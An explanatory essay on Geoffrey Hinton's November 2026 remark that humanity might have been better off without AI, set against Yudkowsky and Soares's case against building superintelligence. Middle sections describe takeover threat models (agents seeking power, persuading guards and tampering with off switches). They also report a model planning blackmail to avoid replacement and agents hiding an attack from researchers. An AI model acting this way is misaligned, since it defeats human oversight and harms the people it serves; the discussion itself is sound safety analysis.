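# Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 remark that humanity might have been better off never developing AI

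## What Hinton said and what the sentence claims

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence. On 3 November 2026 the Guardian published an interview in which he said of AI that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". News sites in several languages repeated the remark over the following days, and some left out "it might be". Hinton's view lies between two firmer ones. Some people think nobody should build AI far more capable than humans, and others think a world without AI would be worse to live in.

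A neural network is a program made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. In the 1980s Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard way of calculating those adjustments, and he kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of his field preferred other methods. According to the profile *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, he did his pioneering work at the University of Toronto, went to Google in 2013, and won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. The Nobel was the 2024 prize in physics. He had resigned from Google in 2023, when Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that he said he regretted his life's work.

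Much of Hinton's worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. The closest systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer. An agent on a long task will adopt subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help it reach the goal it was given. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. Staying switched on is one example, because a system does better at its job if nobody switches it off halfway through. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton's fear that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

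### The interview

The best record of Hinton's wording outside the Guardian is TechRadar's 4 November article *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, which uses his sentence, including the hedge, as its headline.

Hinton made hopeful statements alongside the sentence. He denied being a doomer, a loose and often hostile label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely or nearly certain. He hoped for "radical abundance", a future in which AI makes goods, energy and medicine cheap and plentiful. He also treated the outcome as undecided. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks people will find out within ten years, perhaps sooner, whether they can manage the risks.

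If they can't, he expects "a huge gap between rich and poor" and "society being torn apart", as TechRadar quotes him. Williams adds mass unemployment and serious cultural problems. His quotations read as if they had been translated out of English and back ("catastrophist" where one would expect "doomer"), so his report is a fair guide to the substance of the interview but a poor one to the exact words. In both accounts, the failure Hinton described here is one that people survive, so his remark doesn't have to rest only on the risk of extinction, which he has also warned about.

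He also predicted that within about a year a large AI accident would frighten governments into acting. He accused Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of understanding the dangers but putting money first. Amprazis (2026), in *Ο νονός της AI Geoffrey Hinton λέει πως η ανθρωπότητα ίσως ήταν*, reports that Hinton wants an independent body, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, to run compulsory checks on AI models before companies release them.

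Hinton gave several interviews that autumn, and they are easy to confuse. The best-known figure associated with him is his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity over the coming decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, and a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), both report that figure in connection with a different Guardian interview, published on 13 October, in which Hinton was answering an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

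The 10 to 20 percent figure is a probability of extinction, not of the November remark being true. AI could leave people worse off without killing them, so anyone who accepts that figure should give "better off never developing it" at least the same odds and probably longer consideration, setting aside the chance that humanity would have died out anyway.

In a separate interview with Channel 4 News later in November, Hinton said there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, observed that people love to call him a doomer. If "doomer" means someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, Hinton's October figure gives him grounds to reject the label, at least regarding extinction, but people who apply it to anyone who takes extinction seriously will presumably keep applying it to him.

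### Four phrases

Hinton asserts only a possibility when he says "it might be". He could think the chance is one in ten or two in three, and his claim would hold even if humanity turned out to be better off with AI. To reject it outright, a critic would have to hold that there is no serious chance of AI leaving humanity worse off, and many AI enthusiasts wouldn't go that far. They can accept the remark and still think that developing AI was the right thing to do. Any real disagreement with Hinton has to be about how large the possibility is and what should follow from it.

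Whether we would have been "better off" without AI depends on the measure and on who counts as "we". Suppose ten people each have an income of 10, and AI raises one person's income to 200 and lowers everyone else's to 5. Average income rises from 10 to 24.5, but nine of the ten people are poorer. The group is better off with AI by average income, and better off without it by the income of the typical person. Hinton's talk of a gap between rich and poor suggests that he has something closer to the typical person in mind, though he didn't specify a measure. Income also leaves out some benefits and losses, such as the survival of a patient treated with a drug that AI helped to find, or the loss of a job that gave someone's days some shape. If "we" includes people who haven't been born yet, even a small chance of extinction weighs much more heavily than it does if "we" means everyone alive in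 2026.

"Never developing" is the phrase readers are most likely to misread. The sentence is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if nobody had ever developed AI. It does not cover stopping now, slowing down, or having started the same work thirty years later with better safeguards. A family can think it would have been happier never moving to the city and have no wish to move back, because the children now have schools there and someone else lives in the old house. Hinton's position seems similar. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a summary for Chinese readers of a podcast interview of 6 October, reports him repeatedly saying that AI will not really stop and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risks, since it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. Kennedy puts him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. The November interview also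 fits this position, since compulsory checks before release make sense only if companies go on releasing models. All of this is consistent with the remark, though it would contradict a demand to shut AI down, which he did not make.

The word "it" is also ambiguous. If it covers all neural networks, including those that sort photographs, translate menus and help radiologists read scans, then Hinton was weighing all those uses against the dangers. If it means only the work that leads towards superintelligence, a person could agree with him and still want to keep the software that reads scans. The narrower reading fits his fears better, since a program that only finds tumours has little opportunity to pursue subgoals against anyone. It fits less well with the social breakdown he described, because AI far short of superintelligence could put a great many people out of work. His own research also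 complicates the choice, because both kinds of system use the same basic methods.

### How the press retold it

Several outlets kept the hedge. Αρσενίου (2026) uses the Greek word for "perhaps" in both the headline, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, and the summary beneath it. Others changed the claim's most important phrases.

*Pioneiro da IA diz que mundo estaria melhor sem inteligência artificial* (Antonelli, 2026), published by the Brazilian site Olhar Digital, turns Hinton's remark into a flat assertion, attributed to an AI pioneer, that the world would be better without artificial intelligence. It drops "it might be" and replaces "never developing" with "without", so readers may imagine taking AI away today. A person who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that humanity would have been better off could agree with everything in Hinton's sentence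 and reject Antonelli's version. The article's subheading is about international regulators and compulsory testing, which would be odd requests from someone who had concluded that the world should be rid of AI.

Amprazis kept "perhaps" in his headline, but in the article's summary people would perhaps have been *much* better off. Hinton didn't say how much better off. The French site Developpez.com also kept the hedge in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, le « parrain » de l'IA, estime qu'il se pourrait*, but its summary described him as expressing regret about the technology he helped to create. Regret is a feeling about one's own part in something. A scientist can regret his part in an invention that did more good than harm, or feel no regret about one that went badly for reasons he could not have foreseen. Hinton has voiced regret on other occasions, so the description isn't unfair to him,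 but it describes his feelings, while his remark compared a history with AI to one without it. The same summary has him wondering whether AI has really benefited humanity, which sounds like a question about results so far, but his ten-year horizon shows that most of the results he is worried about lie ahead.

Some articles, including Landymore's (2026) *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* and Williams's, led with the accident Hinton predicted rather than with the remark. The prediction is a different claim, because Hinton has in mind an accident that society would recover from, and it could happen in a world that ends up far better off for having AI. Leading with it is still understandable, since a forecast about next year is more vivid than a counterfactual and events can prove it wrong.

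### Good bets that lose

Suppose a game with one die costs £10 to play. A roll of one to five pays £30, and a six pays nothing. The average payout is five sixths of £30, or £25, so anyone who can afford to lose £10 should play. A player accepts and rolls a six.

Judged in advance, the player's choice was good, because it was sensible given what they knew when they made it. Judged in hindsight, which considers only how the choice turned out, it was bad, because the player is £10 poorer. The player would therefore have been better off not playing, but was not foolish to play. If the game were reversed so that only a six paid, the average return would fall to £5. A player who rolled a six would then have been worse off not playing, but would still have been foolish to play.

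"Would have been better off" is a judgment made in hindsight. If AI does tear society apart, Hinton's sentence will turn out to be true even if every neural network researcher chose reasonably at the time. There is some reason to think that many of the early ones did, or at least that they had no idea what they were risking. TechRadar quotes Hinton's comment from the year before that he "didn't think we'd get here in only 40 years", and he added that he hadn't believed it even ten years earlier. If AI brings radical abundance instead, the remark will turn out to be false, though the companies may still have gambled recklessly and got lucky.

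Hinton accused Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman of understanding the risks and preferring the money. That judges their choices by what they know now, so a good outcome wouldn't clear them. He made this blunt accusation in the same interview as his tentative remark about how things may turn out, and neither claim depends on the other.

Judging a choice before its outcome is known requires calculating its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The die game stops being worth its £10 stake once the chance of losing exceeds two thirds, because a one-in-three chance of £30 is worth exactly £10. For AI, the break-even risk is the probability of extinction at which developing AI and never developing it have equal expected value. Calculating it requires assigning values to abundance, survival and a world without AI, and people disagree about all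 three.

The comparison with a die fails in one respect, because a person who turns the game down knows they still have their £10, while nobody knows what the world without AI would have looked like. Williams called Hinton's remark an opinion "in hindsight", but by Hinton's own reckoning the outcome is still undecided and may remain so for another ten years. Even after that, people will be able to observe only the history in which somebody developed AI, and will have to estimate the other one.

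## Hinton's own position: regret, fear and conditional hope

Hinton has been answering questions about his part in AI's history since 2023, and his answers have changed less in that time than the headlines about them have.

### What he regrets

Hinton voiced regret on leaving Google, in a New York Times interview of 1 May 2023. Prakash reported that his reason was the misuse of AI. Hinton could not see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work.

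In a July 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton called the newspapers' story of an honest scientist who quit so that he could tell the truth a myth. He said he was 75, could no longer program well because he kept forgetting things, and wanted to retire, so he timed his exit to suit the warning. He gave much the same account in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), adding that he had wanted to warn people about superintelligent AI taking control. So he already feared a loss of control in 2023, even if the regret in Prakash's report was about misuse.

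After the Nobel announcement in October 2024, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret. Firstpost quotes him describing one as guilt over "doing something you shouldn't have done", and the other as regret over a choice one would make again in the same circumstances although it "may in the end not end well". He said he felt only the second kind. This is close to the difference between judging a choice in advance and judging it in hindsight, except that the bad outcome hasn't happened and may never happen.

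Hinton told Zhao that guilty regret means having known at the time that the act was wrong. This narrow definition leaves out carelessness. Most people would expect a driver who pulls out without checking the mirror to feel guilty afterwards, even though the driver didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Hinton has come close to admitting this kind of carelessness. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he wished he had worried sooner about the threat to humanity's existence, and noted that Alan Turing had seen it in the early 1950s.

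Hinton's defence is that superintelligence seemed a long way off. He told Zhao that ten years earlier he would have expected a chatbot that answers any question like "a not very good expert" to be about 30 years away. That is a decent defence of a bad forecast, which many people in his field shared, but it doesn't justify leaving the danger for later as well, since a distant danger can still deserve some thought. According to Fortune, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, does say he feels guilt for helping to invent the technology.

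In January 2026 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff". Part of his complaint was that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough, which they could still start to do, though NDTV presented the remark as regret for creating AI. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that he would not undo his work, because AI would have arrived without him perhaps a week later. That answer concerns only his own contribution, whereas the November remark imagines a world in which nobody developed AI. He can therefore believe both that his absence would have changed almost nothing and that humanity might have been better off without AI.

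Hinton used to explain his choice of career with a line from Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb: when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it. By October 2026 he had stopped saying this, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview for El País (Alpañés, 2026), and he admitted to regretting his life's work "to some extent", in Alpañés's paraphrase. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when he was asked at a New York conference in spring 2026 how he compared with Oppenheimer, he joked that Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics.

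In the remark that Booth (2026) reported on 3 November, in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton moved from his own part in AI to humanity's decision to have it at all. He had made similar comments before. In November 2023 he agreed with The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" for a layperson to wish AI would go away, although he thought it far too useful for that to happen. When the One Decision hosts asked whether AI was good for the world, he answered, "If we can keep control of it, yes, otherwise no." Anyone who gives that answer and isn't sure people will keep control has already said most of what Hinton said in November 2026.

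### How a system with a harmless goal could take over

Hinton worries about bad actors, but his argument about losing control doesn't depend on them. It begins with engineers letting AI agents work out their own subgoals, because an agent that can only follow a fixed list of instructions isn't much use. Hinton's usual example is that a system given the goal of getting from Britain to North America will derive the subgoal of getting to an airport.

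A sufficiently capable agent will see a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody asked it to, because staying on helps with almost any goal. It will also see a reason to gain power, since more money, computers and influence would help it achieve nearly anything. Hinton told the Atlantic in September 2026 that a very intelligent AI will often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". Ma reports that he applied this even to a benevolent AI, though he thought it would push people aside only when its task required it.

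In the same interview he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might notice that people produce the carbon dioxide and decide to get rid of them. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world, and that they probably did not intend it to kill them.

The example is more reassuring than it first looks, because the more intelligent system makes the smaller mistake. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a good fraudster understands his victims. Hinton said that more intelligence might make people safer if an AI's main concern were their well-being, but that at present its main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

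People could still switch the system off if they noticed in time and were able to, but Hinton doubts they would manage it, for two reasons. The first is that the AI could talk them out of it. He told Zhao that AI is already almost as good as people at changing minds, and that a much smarter system could tell the people guarding the switch that without it the electricity would stop and people would starve. By then this might be true. Cutting the system off from the internet wouldn't help if it could still talk to its guards. As an example, he cited the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, which he said Donald Trump brought about by talking, without going there. His second reason, from the One Decision interview, is that an AI may be able to tamper with the switch. A system that already decides which jobs run in which data centres would be well placed to do this.

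He also has some evidence that current systems behave this way. In one experiment, researchers let a model read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that the engineer was about to replace it with a better model. The model planned to blackmail the engineer. The researchers had supplied both the threat and the means of resisting it, so the result shows that a model can form such a plan but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary work.

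In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton said the agents had instructions to find a way of exploiting a software flaw, worked out how to cooperate, and then conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers. This example is harder to dismiss than the one about the unfaithful engineer because it didn't depend on an invented scenario.

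Some steps of the argument are stronger than others. A capable agent would very likely see that staying switched on is useful, but whether it would also benefit from taking control depends much more on the size of its goal. Seizing a power station would only distract an agent from booking flights. An agent told to lower carbon dioxide across the whole atmosphere would benefit from controlling power stations, farms, shipping and governments. Hinton's fear is therefore best founded for systems that people trust with large, open-ended tasks, which are also among the most valuable tasks to hand over.

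### Why he expects AI to outgrow people

All of this matters most if AI becomes much more intelligent than its makers. Hinton told The New Yorker that he started worrying late, after concluding that digital systems might already be as good as people. He gave the way they share knowledge as a reason.

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and a company can run many copies with identical weights. Suppose it trains 1,000 copies, each on a different pile of books. Training produces a set of changes to each copy's weights that would improve its performance on its own pile. The company averages the 1,000 sets of changes and applies the result to every copy, so each benefits from all 1,000 piles after training on only one. In a May 2023 BBC interview covered by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people learning separately, where "whenever one person learned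 something, everybody automatically knew it".

People can't do this because no two brains have matching connections, so one person has to put knowledge into words and another has to rebuild it from them. In *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, Confino (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that passing on a knowledge of quantum mechanics would be "a long, painful process". Networks that differ internally have a similar problem. Engineers get round it with distillation, training one network to imitate another's predictions. This is closer to a pupil learning from a teacher, but much faster.

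This sharing is usually less spontaneous than the word "automatically" suggests. Hinton told Zhao that he once asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether he had won a Nobel Prize. It answered that he had not, and that he was confusing the Nobel with the Turing Award. After some argument, it searched the web and corrected its answer. That correction would not have reached other copies of GPT-5 unless OpenAI later trained on the conversation. Companies have to arrange the sharing, but they have good reason to, because it improves their models.

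Copying helps explain why Hinton expects AI to overtake people, and so why he doubts that people could argue with it or switch it off. Copying gives no reason to think that an AI would be hostile.

### What he hopes for

Hinton's hopes are mostly practical. He told One Decision that some industries can sell only so much, but people could absorb almost any amount of health care, so doctors who became five times as efficient could give everybody five times as much. On Newsnight he said that an AI tutor can answer the question a child has just thought of, whereas a teacher in front of a class is in "broadcast mode", answering questions the children hadn't asked. He also takes obvious pleasure in the science. Lichtenberg describes Hinton's delight at the New York conference because an AI had that morning proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős with methods nobody had thought to apply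 to it.

In 2016 Hinton predicted that within five years AI would be reading all medical scans, which is one of its clearest benefits. He now admits that he was wrong by a factor of two or perhaps three. Chatbots, the development that frightened him, arrived much sooner than he had expected. His dates for future developments could therefore be too early or too late.

He told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was "not to stop people developing things". Kennedy's Channel 4 News article of 20 November nevertheless counts him among those who want to slow AI down, and he has given her grounds to do so. He doubted Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China gets there first, and Kennedy quotes him asking whether it would be better to "just try and slow everything down anyway". In October he joined 400 scientists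 in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reported. His position in 2023 also amounted to braking, since he said that companies should not scale up their models further until they understood whether they could control them.

Part of the conflict goes away in practice, because compulsory tests before release, which Hinton also wants, would both steer companies towards safer models and slow them down. He told the Atlantic that the leading companies' support for a slowdown was better than nothing but not good enough without independent evaluators. He doesn't seem to want a permanent stop, or to think one possible. The steering-wheel comparison describes that part of his view well but understates how much delay he would accept.

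### An AI that cares for people as a mother does

In the One Decision interview, Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub. The cub is charming, but it will grow up able to kill its owner, so the owner needs to be sure it won't want to. Hinton doesn't believe anybody can build an AI that is much smarter than people but unable to wipe them out, so he thinks the work has to go into what the AI wants.

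Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent creature controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. In December 2024 he used the example mainly as a warning, saying that evolution had to put a lot of work into making the arrangement succeed even though the two don't differ much in intelligence. By August 2025 he had turned it into a proposal, telling technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts". He had raised the underlying idea earlier, in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said that people might be able to keep AI caring more about them than about itself, "but maybe not".

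The version Hinton gave Zhao in December 2025 goes further. He said a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it for its own sake, even if it is disabled and will never be as clever as she is. He thinks engineers should try to build something that has the same effect in a superintelligent AI, with the AI as the mother and people as the babies. Company bosses would dislike the idea, he said, because they picture AI as a brilliant assistant that does as it's told and leaves them the credit.

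The main objection is that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code and delete its instinct to care for people. Hinton agrees that it could but says it wouldn't want to. Most mothers, he argues, would refuse to switch off their concern for their child to stop the crying from bothering them, because they can see what would happen to the child. If a rogue AI did turn against people, he expects the caring AIs to keep it under control, since nothing else could.

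This is a good answer as far as it goes. It uses the same reasoning as the subgoal argument, because a system that cares about people will see that it would protect them less well if it stopped caring. But the same reasoning would lead a system to protect any goal it has. If engineers get the instinct slightly wrong, so that the AI cares, for example, about keeping people calm rather than about their lives going well, it will have just as good a reason to resist correction. Engineers would therefore have to get the instinct right before the system is too powerful to correct, and Hinton said in July 2025 that nobody knows how to do that. He suggests choosing training data more carefully, as a parent wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he told Zhao that this would not solve the whole problem.

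Hinton dislikes talk of aligning AI with human values because people's values conflict. He compares it to drawing a line parallel to two lines that meet at right angles. His own idea of a maternal AI has the same problem, since an AI that cared about everyone might still have to decide who gets a disputed territory.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that AI researchers are creating beings. In a rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, he writes that they are producing "interactive fiction" that imitates the language of beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. The danger seems likely to remain, though, because an agent that pursues a goal and conceals its actions can do harm whether or not it is a being. Marcus's objection is a bigger problem for the maternal proposal, if that proposal needs an AI that really cares. Hinton could settle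 for a system that reliably behaves as if it cared, but the comparison with mothers would then be less reassuring, because mothers usually do care.

### What he means by "not a doomer"

Hinton has fairly consistently rejected certainty in either direction. In December 2024 he said that anyone who is sure AI will turn out fine is crazy, and so is anyone who is sure it will take over. He said much the same to Zhao a year later. He thinks a bad outcome is likely enough to justify a great deal of effort, but he doesn't expect it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sets his 10 to 20 percent beside the 99.99 percent given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, whom the word "doomer" fits much better.

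In the El País headline, Hinton denies being a doomer and puts the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1 percent. That is far below the range published in the Guardian eight days earlier, though the headline does not specify the time span or the exact outcome. Either number is consistent with both alarm and the denial, since someone can refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing without predicting a crash.

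Hinton can consistently regret having helped to expose people to a risk he didn't foresee and hope that they escape it. The best evidence against his being hopeful comes from the writer Rivka Galchen, who heard him lecture by video to a University of Chicago course in January 2024 and thought him cheerful and "apparently certain" that things would go terribly wrong. He told the students that he had timed his life perfectly and was "going to die before the end". They laughed, and a joke is poor evidence of how likely he thinks disaster is, but people who call him a doomer have some basis for it.

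His denial is less convincing on work and money. When One Decision asked him whether AI would make society more unequal, he said that in a sensible society higher productivity would give everybody more goods and more leisure, but that this was "not what's gonna happen" in most countries. He said the rich would get richer, many people would lose their jobs, and "unless we act quite seriously" the consequences would be bad for most people. He does expect a bad outcome here under present policies, and his hope depends on governments changing them.

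## The position that superintelligence should not be built

Hinton thinks people may still be able to make AI turn out well. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence will kill everybody if anyone builds it with methods like today's, and that governments should stop everyone from trying. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard losing control of superhuman AI as the "default outcome" of building it.

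The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out two conditions that are in its thesis sentence. As quoted in Lawfare, the thesis applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". It leaves open whether a later science of AI could produce a safe one.

### The argument of the book

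The argument has three main premises:

1. Training does not give engineers precise control over what a system wants.
2. Most of the things a system could end up wanting leave no room for people.
3. People cannot correct the first serious failure, because the system responsible will be too powerful to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, but they don't choose the weights themselves and can't read the model's aims from them. They can check its behaviour, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. If a company trains a model by giving high marks to helpful answers, the model might come to want to help people, or it might come to want high marks. ("Want" here means only what a system steers towards, whether or not it feels anything.) As long as helpful answers are the only way to get high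 marks, nobody can tell which has happened. The difference appears when the model becomes capable enough to get the marks some other way.

Evolution is the book's main example of this going wrong. It selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar, which signalled food worth eating. Modern humans know what evolution selected them for but mostly don't care, and they have invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

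The premise that most goals leave no room for people applies even to an AI that doesn't hate anyone, just as a developer can drain a marsh without hating the frogs. People use land and energy that a superintelligence could put to its own purposes, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Hinton's argument about subgoals supports this premise, since a system with almost any large aim would benefit from taking control.

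Even if most conceivable wants have no place for people, training doesn't pick wants at random. Companies train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and reward them for treating people well, so the models' wants may be much closer to human concerns than randomly chosen ones would be. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that close isn't good enough. A system that wanted people to thank it, for example, could get more thanks by drugging people than by leaving them alone.

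The premise about correction makes the other two fatal. When a new airliner has a flaw and crashes, investigators examine the wreck and engineers modify the rest of the fleet. Aviation became safe largely this way. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, no one will be left to investigate it. Tests on earlier systems are of limited help because those systems were too weak to take control and so never had a real opportunity to try.

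Lawfare's account of the book notes that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed out of reach. These are good reasons to think superintelligence is possible, but they don't show that a superintelligence would defeat everybody else on Earth. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with "premises that aren't fully explained".

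### Where Hinton disagrees

A long argument can be fairly convincing at every step and still leave a lot of doubt about its conclusion. If someone gives each of the three premises a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. To reach 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's 10 to 20 percent range, that person would have to lower the chance for one premise to about 19 percent, or for all three to about 53 percent each.

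The comparison is a little unfair to Hinton, because his figure covers the coming decades and so includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If he thought there was an even chance of that, his 15 percent would become 30 percent in a world where somebody does build it, which is still far from "everyone dies".

Hinton mostly accepts the premise about correction, since he doubts that people could switch off a superintelligent system. He also agrees that nobody yet knows how to make a system care. But he doesn't share the premise about training, at least in the strong form the book's argument requires, which is that engineers using anything like present methods will fail to give AI aims that people can live with. His comparison with mothers depends on engineers succeeding. Evolution also had no precise control over what mothers want, and it still produced mothers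 who look after their babies.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show that selection can produce creatures with the wrong aims, and Hinton uses it to show that selection sometimes produces reliable care. Both are right about the biology, but their examples can't establish how often a company would succeed in giving an AI the right aims. Evolution also had a great many generations to get maternal care right, which further weakens Hinton's example.

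### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can support a ban without thinking disaster is nearly certain. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a short statement that reads, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the prohibition to remain until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

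Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the statement, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, whose politics differ widely. The statement is short enough that people can sign it for very different reasons. Its organisers listed extinction, economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and national security among their concerns.

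The statement is brief, and its signatories don't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, which country's public has to agree, or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. The safety condition could also be very hard to meet, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was controllable before anyone had built one to examine. The ban might therefore last for decades or permanently, which Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably accept.

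Hinton's signature is harder to reconcile with his later comparison of regulation to a steering wheel, since a prohibition on superintelligence is a brake. He may have meant that regulators should leave most AI development alone and forbid one dangerous kind until somebody shows how to control it. If so, his view is much closer to that of people who want a ban than the comparison suggests, though he still doesn't share the book's near-certainty.

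### Opposing superintelligence and opposing AI

Most people who want to ban superintelligence don't want to ban AI. When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, it contrasted superintelligence with AI tools, which it said could bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance".

Few of them, then, hold the literal claim that humanity should never have developed AI. Many signatories would most like a world with useful AI tools and no superintelligence, which requires somebody to have developed AI. They would prefer a world without any AI only if they thought developing the tools would lead to superintelligence whatever governments did. Signatories can therefore disagree with Hinton's remark if they are confident that a ban would work, but they have a strong reason to accept it if they expect a ban to fail.

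Banning superintelligence while keeping useful AI would be hard in practice. A frontier model that helps a chemist today may also be a step towards superintelligence, and a regulator can't permit the help without permitting the step. A ban would probably have to limit how capable a system may become, or how much computing power a company may use to train it. Too high a limit might not prevent superintelligence, and too low a limit would take away tools that the signatories want to keep.

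### What the public thinks

The ban could be lifted only with "strong public buy-in", so public opinion bears on it directly as well as through elections. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 percent thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said AI was developing too quickly.

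Most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, even when they can answer "not sure." Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63 percent said too quickly, 2 percent said too slowly, and 16 percent chose "not sure." In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said "too fast."

The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Pollsters get larger majorities when they ask people to choose between care and speed. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to build AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other option, to go quickly and accept mistakes along the way, was unappealing.

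The most direct evidence on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the statement. It surveyed American adults and reported that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. SiliconANGLE reports that the survey had 2,000 respondents and that 64 percent thought efforts to develop superhuman AI should stop until someone proves it safe, or stop altogether. The institute wanted this result, and "until proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. The 64 percent also includes both people who want a pause and people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure how many agree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

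Americans' general attitudes to AI are more negative than positive, however pollsters ask. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and excluded polls of volunteers, which can be badly wrong. In the Pew survey he used, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle option. In 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one.

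Roser also cites a Quinnipiac University question from September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. He concludes that 73 percent believe there is such a risk, which seems fair, but the question doesn't measure how large they think it is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others.

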